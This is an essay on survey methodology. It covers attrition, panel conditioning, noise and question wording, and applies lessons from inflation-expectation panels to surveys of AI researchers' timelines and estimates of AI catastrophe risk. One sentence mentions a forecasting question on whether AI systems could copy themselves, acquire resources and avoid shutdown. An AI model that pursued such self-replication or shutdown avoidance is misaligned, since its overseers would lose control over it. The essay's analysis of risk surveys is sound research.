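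*Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* reports a simulation of 500 two-wave panels in which leaving depended partly on the current answer. Among one group of people who had said no in the first wave, the true share who would say yes in the second was 57%. A method that relied on recorded traits to account for who left estimated about 63%, and its 95% interval missed the true value in every panel. The method of Hirano and colleagues estimated 57%, and its interval included the true value in 98% of the panels. But the simulated people left in the way that method assumes, so the simulation shows how much error the wrong assumption can cause, but gives little evidence about which assumption suits a real panel.

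The newcomers must themselves represent the population, but people who agree to replace missing respondents tend to resemble the people who did respond. A refreshment sample with a 15% response rate, like that of ESPAI's 2023 wave, would need correcting too. The method also assumes that the population is the same in both waves. In a growing field, the organizers would have to ask newcomers when they entered it and use only those who could have been in the first wave.

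### Forecasters who come and go

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose membership changes over time, has asked American forecasters about the economy every quarter since 1968. Most users follow its "consensus", the average or median of whoever answered. Engelberg, Manski and Williams compared the consensus for inflation and economic growth between 1992 and 2006 with the individual forecasts behind it. Panel members give probabilities for ranges of outcomes, so the researchers could work out each person's median and uncertainty. They then plotted each forecaster's change from one quarter to the next as an arrow. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2001, around the September 11 attacks, nearly everyone's expected growth fell. But some forecasters became more certain and others less, which a consensus of single-number forecasts can't show.

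Engelberg and colleagues concluded that changes in the consensus are always hard to interpret in principle and often in practice. Users could ignore turnover if the organizers recruited new members at random from a stable population and if members' decisions to reply were unrelated to their beliefs, but Engelberg and colleagues saw no evidence for either condition. They suggest following individuals or a sub-panel with fixed membership, and also offer a milder version of the worst-case bounds. This version includes everyone who answered in either of two quarters and assumes that the missing people's beliefs changed within the range seen among those who answered both times. If the changes among the 200 stayers in the example ranged from −5 to +10 points, the 100 leavers would now average between 9% and 24%, and the full group between 9% and 14%. The full group's range is far narrower than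 the worst-case range of 6% to 39.3%, but it still includes the original 10%. The assumption fails if people left because their beliefs had changed drastically.

Turnover probably distorts the consensus very little, at least through members who join or leave for good. Clements (2021), in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, studied 96 quarterly rounds from 1991 to 2014. An average round had about 39 respondents, of whom 1.4 were new and 1.4 were answering for the last time. Clements mainly studied accuracy, but also tested whether newcomers' and leavers' forecasts were systematically higher or lower than everyone else's. Most of the differences were too small to detect. In the clearest one, people about to leave gave forecasts of current-quarter growth that were 0.036 percentage points lower than the others'. With so few leavers per round, their departure would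 move the average by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

Oinonen and Paloviita (2014), in *Analysis of aggregated inflation expectations based on the ECB SPF survey*, used sub-panels with fixed membership to check the European Central Bank's equivalent survey, and also found no systematic distortion. Distortion from regular members skipping rounds is harder to rule out. Clements cites work by López-Pérez suggesting that fewer forecasters answer the European survey when the outlook is more uncertain, so the replies may understate uncertainty at those times.

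### A field that keeps filling up

This reassurance doesn't extend to surveys about AI, where newcomers can make up a much larger share of respondents and differ much more from the rest. Professional forecasts of next year's inflation seldom differ by more than a few percentage points, while estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI range from zero to well over 50%.

The share of newcomers is also high. Zhang and colleagues' list of 2018 conference authors had 2,652 names, and AI Impacts' list of 2021 authors had around 8,500 before the team halved it. Some of the growth may come from differences in how the two teams compiled their lists. But taken at face value, the numbers mean that at least two thirds of the 2021 authors were not on the 2018 list. If newcomers differ from everyone else by one point, the average for AI researchers moves by about 0.7 points. In the Survey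 of Professional Forecasters, the same gap would move the average by 0.04 points per round.

Because ESPAI draws a new sample each time, people can also affect its results by leaving the field. A researcher who decides that AI is too dangerous to work on may move into policy, stop publishing at machine learning conferences and so no longer be on the list from which the next sample is drawn. Someone drawn in by the promise of AI may take their place. Average concern in the survey would then fall even though no one had become less worried.

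On timelines, though, respondents' time in the field was not significantly linked to when they expected HLMI in 2023, so an influx of young researchers is unlikely to explain much of the thirteen-year fall. AI Impacts could check this more directly by comparing its 2016 respondents with the 2023 respondents who were already in the field in 2016. That comparison would still leave out researchers who left in between.

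A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey results suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk were less likely to open the survey. If so, weights based on public information about nonrespondents would leave most of the bias in place.

### When the sample is a guest list

In some polls, the organizers choose who belongs to the group. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy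 better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2033.

The difference between these numbers and ESPAI's 5% and 2047 from 2023 isn't good evidence that experts are becoming alarmed, because the surveys asked different people about different things. The summit's AGI is an easier target than HLMI, which covers every task. A commenter who compared the two surveys attributed most of the difference in the spread of answers to who was asked, and little to the two and a quarter years between them. That is plausible, since people who think AGI is a century away are unlikely to make a career in AI safety, and so are less likely to attend the summit.

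The results include only people who accepted an invitation, answered the questions and agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. One commenter complained that the organizers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. The post's author agreed that the guests leaned toward those ideas, but doubted that the memos sent before the event had swayed the answers much. Another commenter listed five groups with distinct views, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

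The guest list has a large effect on the headline figures because there are so few respondents. Nine of the 59 gave a probability of 70% or more. Without those nine, the mean would drop from 34% to below 28%, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Weighting can't correct for this because it requires a known population to match, and nobody has a list of all AI safety leaders.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the summit, held an earlier one in 2023 with about 160 guests. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* explains that the organizers wanted a mix of people who could make useful connections, rather than the people doing the most valuable work, and expected those with fewer contacts in the field to benefit most. The mix of guests can therefore change with the aims of each event. CEA doesn't appear to have published a survey from 2023, so there is nothing to compare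 the 2026 figures with. If the organizers poll the guests at a future summit, they could ask the 59 people from 2026 the same questions again, whether or not they are invited back.

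## Does being questioned repeatedly change the answers?

Questioning the same 59 people again would rule out changes in who was surveyed, but answering the first questionnaire could still change their later answers. Someone who has written down a probability of human extinction has had to think about it, may have read more since, and may remember the number. Repeated questioning makes little difference to most answers about social attitudes, but Americans who answered monthly questions about inflation lowered their forecasts by about 2.6 percentage points over a year, in a period when actual inflation was mostly around 1.5%.

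### How a first interview can alter the second

Respondents who struggle to forecast inflation in a survey may check the official figure afterwards, or start noticing news stories they used to skip. Their later answers then drift toward what well-informed people think. For inflation this drift is predictably downward, because households usually guess too high. AI risk has no official figure, and a curious respondent might come across a famous researcher's warning or a sceptic's rebuttal of it, so learning could push measured concern up or down.

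Other people repeat their earlier answers. They remember saying 10% and write it again because they don't want to look fickle or rethink the question. This flattens any trend, and a panel full of such people would look stable even as their beliefs changed.

Practice with the answer format can also change answers. Suppose ten people all think the risk is about 5%, but one of them enters 50 in the first wave to mean "no idea". The average is 9.5%. If that person has learned the format by the second wave and enters 5, the average falls to 5% even though nobody has changed their mind. Errors in reporting low probabilities are mostly upward, because nobody can answer below zero, so practice will tend to produce a false decline in average concern, with less effect on the median.

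Respondents also learn which answers lead to fewer questions. In the European Central Bank's monthly survey of households, anyone who says prices will stay exactly the same skips the question about how much they will change, and the software records a forecast of zero. *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) found that the share of zeros rose by about ten percentage points over 24 interviews. If a survey about AI asked only worried people to explain themselves, experienced members would have a reason to report less worry, and the bias would be reversed if it asked only unworried people. Organizers can predict the direction of this effect by timing each route through their questionnaire.

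### Twelve months of questions about inflation

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run its Survey of Consumer Expectations online every month since 2013. The survey uses a rotating panel of about 1,300 Americans. About 150 join each month, and members stay for up to twelve months in a row. They say whether they expect inflation or deflation over the next year and give a rate. They then assign probabilities totaling 100% to ten ranges, from deflation of 12% or more to inflation of 12% or more.

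Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, wanted to separate the effect of having taken the survey before from people's temperaments and from what was happening to prices. They modelled each answer as

answer = person's usual level + effect of the calendar period + effect of the interview number + noise

The usual level accounts for people who always guess high, and the calendar term accounts for whatever moved everyone at the time. The interview effect is the average difference that remains between, say, someone's fifth interview and their first. Kim and Binder estimated it from people who completed all twelve interviews, which gave them almost 56,000 answers between June 2013 and October 2020. The table shows some results from their *Online Appendix* (2022) as percentage-point changes since the first interview. Uncertainty is the width of the range that holds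 the middle half of a person's probabilities.

| Interview | Expected inflation | Uncertainty | Size of forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −2.02 |
| 3 | −1.78 | −1.15 | −2.92 |
| 6 | −2.24 | −1.64 | −3.69 |
| 9 | −2.49 | −1.89 | −4.17 |
| 12 | −2.55 | −2.04 | −4.29 |

About half of the drop in expected inflation had happened by the second interview. Kim and Binder think the first interview prompts people to pay attention to inflation by looking up statistics, talking to acquaintances or thinking about prices they have seen. The fall in errors fits this explanation, as do the differences between groups. Forecasts fell by 2.2 points after one interview among the quarter of people who were most uncertain at first, but changed little among the least uncertain quarter. Retirees and people with more education or income also changed their forecasts less, as did the 52% who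 knew that savings earning 1% lose value when inflation is 2%. Forecasts of people's own earnings, which they presumably followed already, fell by only 0.8 points over the year.

The format of the question made a large difference. When Kim and Binder replaced the single rate each person typed in with the average implied by that person's spread of probabilities, the effect was only about half a point. Almost a third of newcomers typed a rate beyond 12% in one direction or the other, and then saw a list of ranges in which anything beyond 12% fell into the extreme categories. Some of the learning probably happened within that first interview. Respondents who are offered ranges for the probability of an AI catastrophe may likewise learn from them what counts as a normal answer, before the second wave.

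Economists at the New York Fed had argued that repeated questioning should not distort the trend. Members join and leave at a steady rate, so the mix of new and experienced people stays the same, and a constant bias cancels out when one month's figure is subtracted from another's. But Kim and Binder found that the bias wasn't constant. Between July 2014 and February 2015, when the oil price halved, repeat participants' forecasts fell by only 0.27 points, and newcomers' forecasts responded about 50% more strongly to petrol prices than those of the most experienced members. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, newcomers expected inflation of 11.5% and everyone else 2.4%.

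The same thing could happen in a panel on AI. If a new system frightens the public, people who have spent a year answering questions about AI may already have considered that possibility or become used to such news. The panel would then miss much of the reaction it was meant to record.

### Newcomers as a yardstick

To detect panel conditioning, researchers compare new and experienced panel members who answer in the same wave. A difference between the groups can't be due to news events or question wording, because these are the same for both. It could still be due to attrition, because the experienced group includes only people who stayed in the panel.

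The University of Michigan's consumer survey interviews people at most twice, six months apart. Between 1980 and 2021, their inflation expectations averaged 4.7% in first interviews and 3.5% in second ones, which looks like a conditioning effect of 1.2 points. But only about 60% of people returned for the second interview. When Kim and Binder compared only people who took part both times, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. Most of the apparent effect came from people who never returned, whose first answers must have averaged roughly 6%.

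The New York estimates in the table avoid this problem because they include only people who completed the panel. However, analysts then have to wait until newcomers have finished before they know whom to include, and people who complete twelve interviews may be unusually willing to learn. Kim and Binder therefore repeated the analysis on people who had skipped a month and on people who took part six times or fewer, and found similar effects.

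Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche applied the same idea to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, in a 2017 study that Kim and Binder describe. They compared the 2008 answers of people who had already taken part in 2006 with those of people who were new in 2008 and took part again in 2010. Everyone in the comparison completed two interviews, so differences in who dropped out could not explain differences between the groups. About 12% of the core questions they tested differed between the groups at the 5% significance level. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so conditioning had a detectable effect on roughly one question in fourteen.

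NORC, which runs the AmeriSpeak panel of American households, also found "at best, minor effects" among the panel's members. It added that even these probably arise only in certain situations, such as repeated measures over time, which panel surveys use to track beliefs about AI risk.

Inflation forecasts probably shift so much more than social attitudes for two reasons. The General Social Survey reinterviews people after two years, and the New York survey does so after one month. People also already have opinions on many of the subjects in an attitude survey, but few have a figure in mind for next year's inflation. Most people presumably don't have a figure in mind for the probability of an AI catastrophe either.

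A fixed panel has no newcomers to compare with veterans. Everyone joined on the same date, so the number of interviews rises as time passes, and a fall in the average answer could come from repeated interviewing or from changes over time. A rotating panel has the same problem when it is new. The European Central Bank launched its household survey in April 2020, and nobody in it had taken part before. Over the next year, the average inflation forecast fell simply because members had gained experience with the survey. Gautier and Montornès could measure this effect only because new households kept joining.

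The data covered more than 950,000 answers from about 105,000 people in up to eleven countries. One-year inflation forecasts fell by about half a percentage point after the first interview, 1.5 points by the sixth and 2 to 2.5 points after a year. The estimates for the first six months were similar regardless of how long people stayed in the panel. After that, the effect was larger among people who stayed longest, so the figures for later interviews may still partly reflect who dropped out.

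### Better beliefs or better answers?

Kim and Binder also consider the rival explanation that people's beliefs stay the same and only their reporting improves. Suppose each answer is the person's actual belief plus a positive error whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average error is then e^(σ²/2). If practice cuts σ from 1.5 to 1, the average error falls from 3.1 points to 1.6, so measured expectations drop by about 1.4 points on average even though nobody has learned anything about inflation.

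The two explanations lead to opposite advice. If people only learn how to report their beliefs, their first answers are the worst ones to keep. If they learn from the survey, their first answers are the most representative, and later ones come from an unusually attentive group. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations*, take this view and recommend discarding everything after the first wave of the New York survey.

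Kim and Binder favour learning as the explanation but say they can't rule out reporting error, and the two may occur together. Their best evidence is that the effect varies with economic conditions. In the Michigan survey, repeat participants' inflation forecasts were 0.82 points lower than newcomers' in 1982, when inflation was falling fast, and 0.37 points higher in 2021, when it was rising. The effect of practice in filling in forms shouldn't depend on the inflation rate. The median answer is also evidence against the simple error model. The median error in that model is one point whatever the value of σ, so the median answer should fall less than the average, but Kim and Binder found that the two fell by about the same amount.

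The European results give weaker support to the learning explanation. After 24 interviews, the typical forecast error had shrunk by about one point, while the forecasts themselves had fallen by at least two. Gautier and Montornès conclude that better forecasting explains only about half of the effect, and suspect that tired respondents choosing "exactly the same" explain part of the rest. Timing may also partly explain the contrast with the New York survey. Most of the American data come from years of low inflation, when a lower answer was nearly always more accurate, but the European data include the surge of 2022, when it often wasn't. A panel's answers can therefore move steadily in one direction, and its members can grow more certain, even though learning explains only part of the change. Nobody can check long-run forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes in the same way.

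### Months of argument about AI risk

Two projects have questioned people about AI risk repeatedly and intensively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions in past forecasting contests) and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

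Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved the other's views".

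The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two AI experts, and the rest were concerned experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was the probability by 2100 of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that left a tiny or destitute population for a million years or more. Both groups' forecasts changed little, and the final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants.

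The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point, averaged over the possible answers. The groups were much closer on a broader question, the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including major population decline and very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

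These projects are a lopsided but useful test of panel conditioning, because participants were given arguments, reading lists and weeks to reconsider, while an ordinary survey only asks for a number. If thinking about the question again were enough to shift people like these, their estimates should have shifted here. A questionnaire every few months seems unlikely to do more.

That inference has some gaps. Neither project compared its participants with similar people who had answered only once. Reluctance to back down would also produce stable answers, and participants who have defended a number in front of a team have more reason to stick to it than someone filling in a form alone. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a check on their accuracy. Measuring change in percentage points can also hide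 movement near zero. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 0.2% would have doubled their estimate, but the gap between the groups would have looked the same.

The tournament also took place in a quiet period, closing on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In the inflation surveys, the gaps between new and experienced members were widest when something dramatic happened. The tournament ended too early to test whether its participants would have reacted to ChatGPT as other experts did.

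### Should experts be harder to condition?

Most of the evidence suggests that repeated questioning changes answers less among people who already follow a subject, since they have less to learn from a question about it. In a quarterly survey of American company executives, Kim and Binder found that inflation forecasts fell by 0.2 to 0.33 points over six months, compared with 2.2 points among households in the New York survey. Some of the difference arises because the executives answered less often. In the European survey, Gautier and Montornès classed households as attentive if their first estimate of current inflation was within two points of the actual rate. About 40% of households met this test. Repeated questioning had almost no effect on the forecasts of attentive households, while those of inattentive households fell by about three points.

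That contrast is probably exaggerated, because some people are classed as inattentive after giving one extreme figure, and their next answer will usually be less extreme whether or not they have learned anything. The direction is still believable, and it matches the executives' results.

But experts on AI have not necessarily thought about whether it will end in disaster. On that subject, the ESPAI respondents who had given little thought to AI's social impacts may be more like inattentive households than professional forecasters. A researcher who works on language models probably has a view on when AI will write a hit song, which a survey is unlikely to change, but may never have estimated the probability of human extinction before taking ESPAI.

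Professional economic forecasters show a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Clements found that newcomers' first single-number forecasts of growth and inflation were no less accurate than those of regular members. But when newcomers had to assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, which they seldom do in their ordinary work, they reported more uncertainty than the regulars. In fourth-quarter surveys, the variance of their inflation distributions was higher by about half the average level. Practice may have made the regulars more confident, or they may have been more confident to begin with.

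Repeated questioning should change the public's answers more easily, but typical polls offer less opportunity for this unless they draw on an online panel. NORC had run more than 1,200 client surveys on its AmeriSpeak panel by the time it studied the panel, so a respondent who is new to one poll about AI may have answered several others. Pollsters can ask respondents whether they have taken a survey about AI in the past year, then compare the answers of those who have and those who haven't.

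The interval between waves probably matters as much as expertise. LEAP surveys its members far more often than ESPAI did, and it adds feedback and prizes, which give people another reason to look things up. ESPAI's 49 matched respondents were surveyed three years apart. If a six-month gap shrinks the effect on ordinary households' inflation forecasts to 0.3 points, the first survey should have little effect on AI researchers' answers three years later. Conditioning is therefore an unlikely explanation for the later HLMI dates they gave the second time.

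## How can a change of mind be told from noise or a change of wording?

People often give a different number when asked the same question again, even if their beliefs haven't changed. Few AI researchers already have a date for HLMI in mind, so most work one out during the survey. On another day they might think of different considerations or round to a different number. A panel records these differences as change, and any edit to the question adds more apparent change.

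### Asking again before anything has happened

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which people's answers agree when they answer the same question twice and have had no reason to change their minds. Researchers usually express it as the correlation between the two sets of answers. They often wait a few weeks before repeating the question, because after a day people still remember their answers, and after a year some will have changed their minds.

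In the simplest model, each answer is the person's belief plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. Suppose people's HLMI dates have a standard deviation of 30 years and a reliability of 0.8. If nobody's belief changes, the difference between one person's two answers has a standard deviation of 30 × √(2 × 0.2), or 19 years. If the errors also follow a bell curve, about six people in ten will move their date by more than ten years. Most of this noise cancels out in an average of 100 people, so it is a much bigger problem for claims about individuals than for claims about the group.

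Nobody appears to have published a short-interval retest of AI timelines or of probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The closest is the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 49 matched respondents answered twice, more than three years apart. After that long, a weak correlation between their two sets of answers could mean that people changed their minds or that they never had a firm view.

A panel with three waves can separate real changes of mind from noise without a quick retest. Noise weakens the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are, while real changes build up over time. If the correlation is 0.6 between adjacent waves and 0.45 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8, and the beliefs themselves correlate at 0.75 from one wave to the next. This assumes that answers are equally noisy in every wave and that a person's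 errors in different waves are unrelated. The second assumption fails if people remember their old answers and repeat them.

ESPAI's existing data could provide a rough check on reliability within a single wave. In 2023, 2,704 people answered the question on the long-run effects of HLMI, and nearly all respondents also got one of three questions about human extinction. Grace and colleagues report that the answers were similar for the group as a whole, but not how closely each person's two answers agreed. Anyone could work that out from the anonymized data online. The result would be hard to interpret on its own, because the questions differ slightly and people answered them in one sitting. But if people often wrote 2% for one question and 20% for the other, a change of that size between waves would be weak evidence of a change of mind.

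### Converts who never converted

Unreliable answers distort results most when analysts count people who switched sides. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and the other 600 put it lower. Nobody changes their mind, but in each wave one person in ten, at random, gives an answer on the wrong side of 10%. The first wave counts 420 people as worried, 360 correctly and 60 wrongly. In the second wave, 90 of those 420 seem to have stopped worrying and 90 of the other 580 seem to have started, so the total is still 420. An analyst with only these answers would count 180 changes of mind, and some of those 180 people would probably give reasons for changing if asked.

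Sorting people by their first answers causes a related mistake, called regression toward the mean. Those who gave the highest numbers include some who really are that worried and some whose error happened to be large and upward. The second group's errors will probably be smaller next time. On average,

second answer = group average + reliability × (first answer − group average)

If the group average is 10% and the reliability is 0.8, people who first said 50% will average about 42% the next time, and people who first said 0% will average about 2%, even if no one has changed their mind. Analysts could mistake this noise for the most alarmed experts calming down and the least alarmed growing more worried. They can avoid this by grouping people by their answers in one wave and measuring the change between two later waves, which the unusual errors from the first wave don't affect.

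For one LEAP question, most of the large individual changes could be noise, but the average change probably isn't. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's members forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

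About 74% of people stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Noise alone would produce about as many large rises as large falls, so we can't tell from these figures who really changed their mind. But if individual changes typically varied by about a point, the average of 264 of them would have a standard error of only 0.06, and the average forecast rose by at least 0.20 in both groups.

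The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. This is compatible with a change of only a fifth of a point, because someone who gives Level 7 a 35% chance and Level 8 a 34% chance can change their most likely level with only a slight shift.

### Same question, different format

ESPAI gives half its respondents a list of probabilities and asks for a number of years for each. It gives the other half a list of periods and asks for probabilities. The 49 matched respondents were divided between the same two formats. Someone who answered consistently would express the same beliefs in either format, but in 2023 the group that gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

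The software assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain a gap that large. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap is also present in the raw answers. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

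The same pattern appeared in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues reported that asking for years made timelines 57% shorter in 2019, but their coefficient of −0.57 on the logarithm of the wait works out at 43%. They called for research into the cause. A list of periods may prompt people to start near zero and work upward, while a request for the 50% year may prompt them to think of a typical date. Each ESPAI respondent answered in only one format, so nobody knows how many would contradict themselves if they answered in both.

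Question format distorts the measured change only if the mix of formats changes between waves. If one wave had used only the list of periods and the next only the list of probabilities, the forecast date for HLMI would have seemed to move 17 years closer, which is more than the thirteen-year drop between 2022 and 2023. That drop is not an artefact of this kind, because the date also fell by more than twelve years among people who gave years in both waves. In 2016, ESPAI's organizers mistakenly asked about 40 years for HLMI and 50 years for everything else, and they have kept the 40-year question since then so that the answers stay comparable.

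Changing what a question asks about can matter even more than changing its format. The clearest example is the gap of about 70 years between the 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. On that basis, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question on HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The three figures don't measure quite the same thing, since AI could reach human level in most research areas and still be unable to do every task, but a headline writer could use any of them.

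Questions about catastrophe are less sensitive to wording, but the differences are still as large as the changes that people want to detect. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and 47% gave at least that chance to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question lowered the figure to 41%, while specifying that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI raised it from 47% to 51%. The last result is odd, because extinction caused by loss of control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, but the four-point difference may be chance. The 13-point range across these wordings is wider than the ten-point fall in the "extremely bad" figure between 2022 and 2023.

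Some wording changes don't affect the answers, and organizers can check by giving the old and new versions to random halves of the sample. Grace and colleagues did this in the 2023 ESPAI when they added research on bias to their examples of AI safety research. The two halves gave almost the same answers about how much society should prioritize such research (p = 0.56), so they could combine the answers and continue the series.

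### From three answers to one curve

The analysts derived the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI from three answers per person, after discarding answers that made no sense, such as a lower chance of HLMI within 20 years than within 10. On the survey's timing questions, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one answer of this kind in 2023, as did 38 of 711 in 2022. These counts are a minimum estimate of how many people misread a question or typed carelessly, since most careless answers still make sense.

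Next, the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Gamma distributions are lopsided curves that start at zero and have no upper limit, and two numbers, the shape and the scale, determine each curve. For example, someone who gave the median answers in 2023 gave a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years closely matches those answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. Averaging everyone's curves gave the 2047 date.

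A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method caused this by treating a miss of five percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale, although the difference between 94% and 99% matters much more than the one between 50% and 55%. Adamczewski tried a better measure of error, other families of curves, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. None of them changed the combined forecast much, so the poor fits are mainly a problem for studying individuals.

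How analysts combine the curves matters far more. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 90%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he examined, the median gave later dates than the mean at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. He also merged the answers on HLMI and FAOL with equal weight because he considers them two versions of one question. The table shows how much his choices change the 2023 results.

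| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure for FAOL is six years earlier than the published 2116. The even-odds date in the last row is 26 years later than the published HLMI date, although no respondent's answer changed. That difference is twice the drop between 2022 and 2023.

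Adamczewski argues for merging the HLMI and FAOL dates because readers will remember only one number and will otherwise pick the one they like. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL, six of them only for HLMI and one for both. But a merged date answers neither of the questions that people were asked, and a change in it could come from either one. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The median is especially weak for tracking opinion on FAOL, because respondents split into one cluster who think it almost impossible by 2080 or 2100 and another who think it almost certain. A few people moving between clusters, or a few more replies from one side, can therefore change the median a lot.

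Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives extreme answers more weight. It multiplies the odds given by n people and takes the nth root, so forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, while 0.1% and 10% combine to 1.0%. The ordinary average barely changes (5.5% against 5.05%). The geometric mean would suit probabilities of extinction, where people can disagree by a factor of a hundred, but a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero. Adamczewski couldn't use it for ESPAI's dates without first altering the extreme answers, because so many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%.

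Mixing methods can reverse the direction of a trend. Zhang and colleagues took the median of respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, and drew one gamma curve from the two. They argued that this is less sensitive to outliers, and as a check they also ran the averaging method they had originally planned. Their method gives an HLMI date of 2058 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for their new 2019 sample, a move of two years later. Someone who compared their 2060 with the published 2016 figure of 2061 would conclude that the date had moved a year earlier.

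A similar problem may arise in future waves, because AI Impacts plans to analyze them with Adamczewski's code. Suppose the next survey gives a 50% date of 2060. That would be 13 years later than the 2023 date for HLMI under the old method, but 13 years earlier than the 2023 date for full automation under Adamczewski's preferred method. The organizers can avoid confusion by reanalyzing every earlier wave with whichever method they choose.

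### Does the movement match the learning?

Probabilities allow one more check, which doesn't require knowing what people should have believed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the principle that rational people don't expect their own beliefs to rise or fall on average. Someone who expects to put the risk at 15% next month already has reason to put it at 15% today. Today's belief p must therefore equal the average of the beliefs q the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

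They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Because the average of q is p,

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

If someone updates by Bayes' rule, the average movement in their belief equals the average drop in their uncertainty, whatever the news is and however it arrives. For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives a 25% chance to two heads. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0%, and the movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty also falls by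 3/16, from 0.25 × 0.75 to zero.

Suppose a panel member puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and 5% over five waves. The four changes of 0.10 give a movement of 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. Uncertainty begins and ends at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so it hasn't fallen. This person may have been answering at random, or overreacting to each piece of news and then forgetting it.

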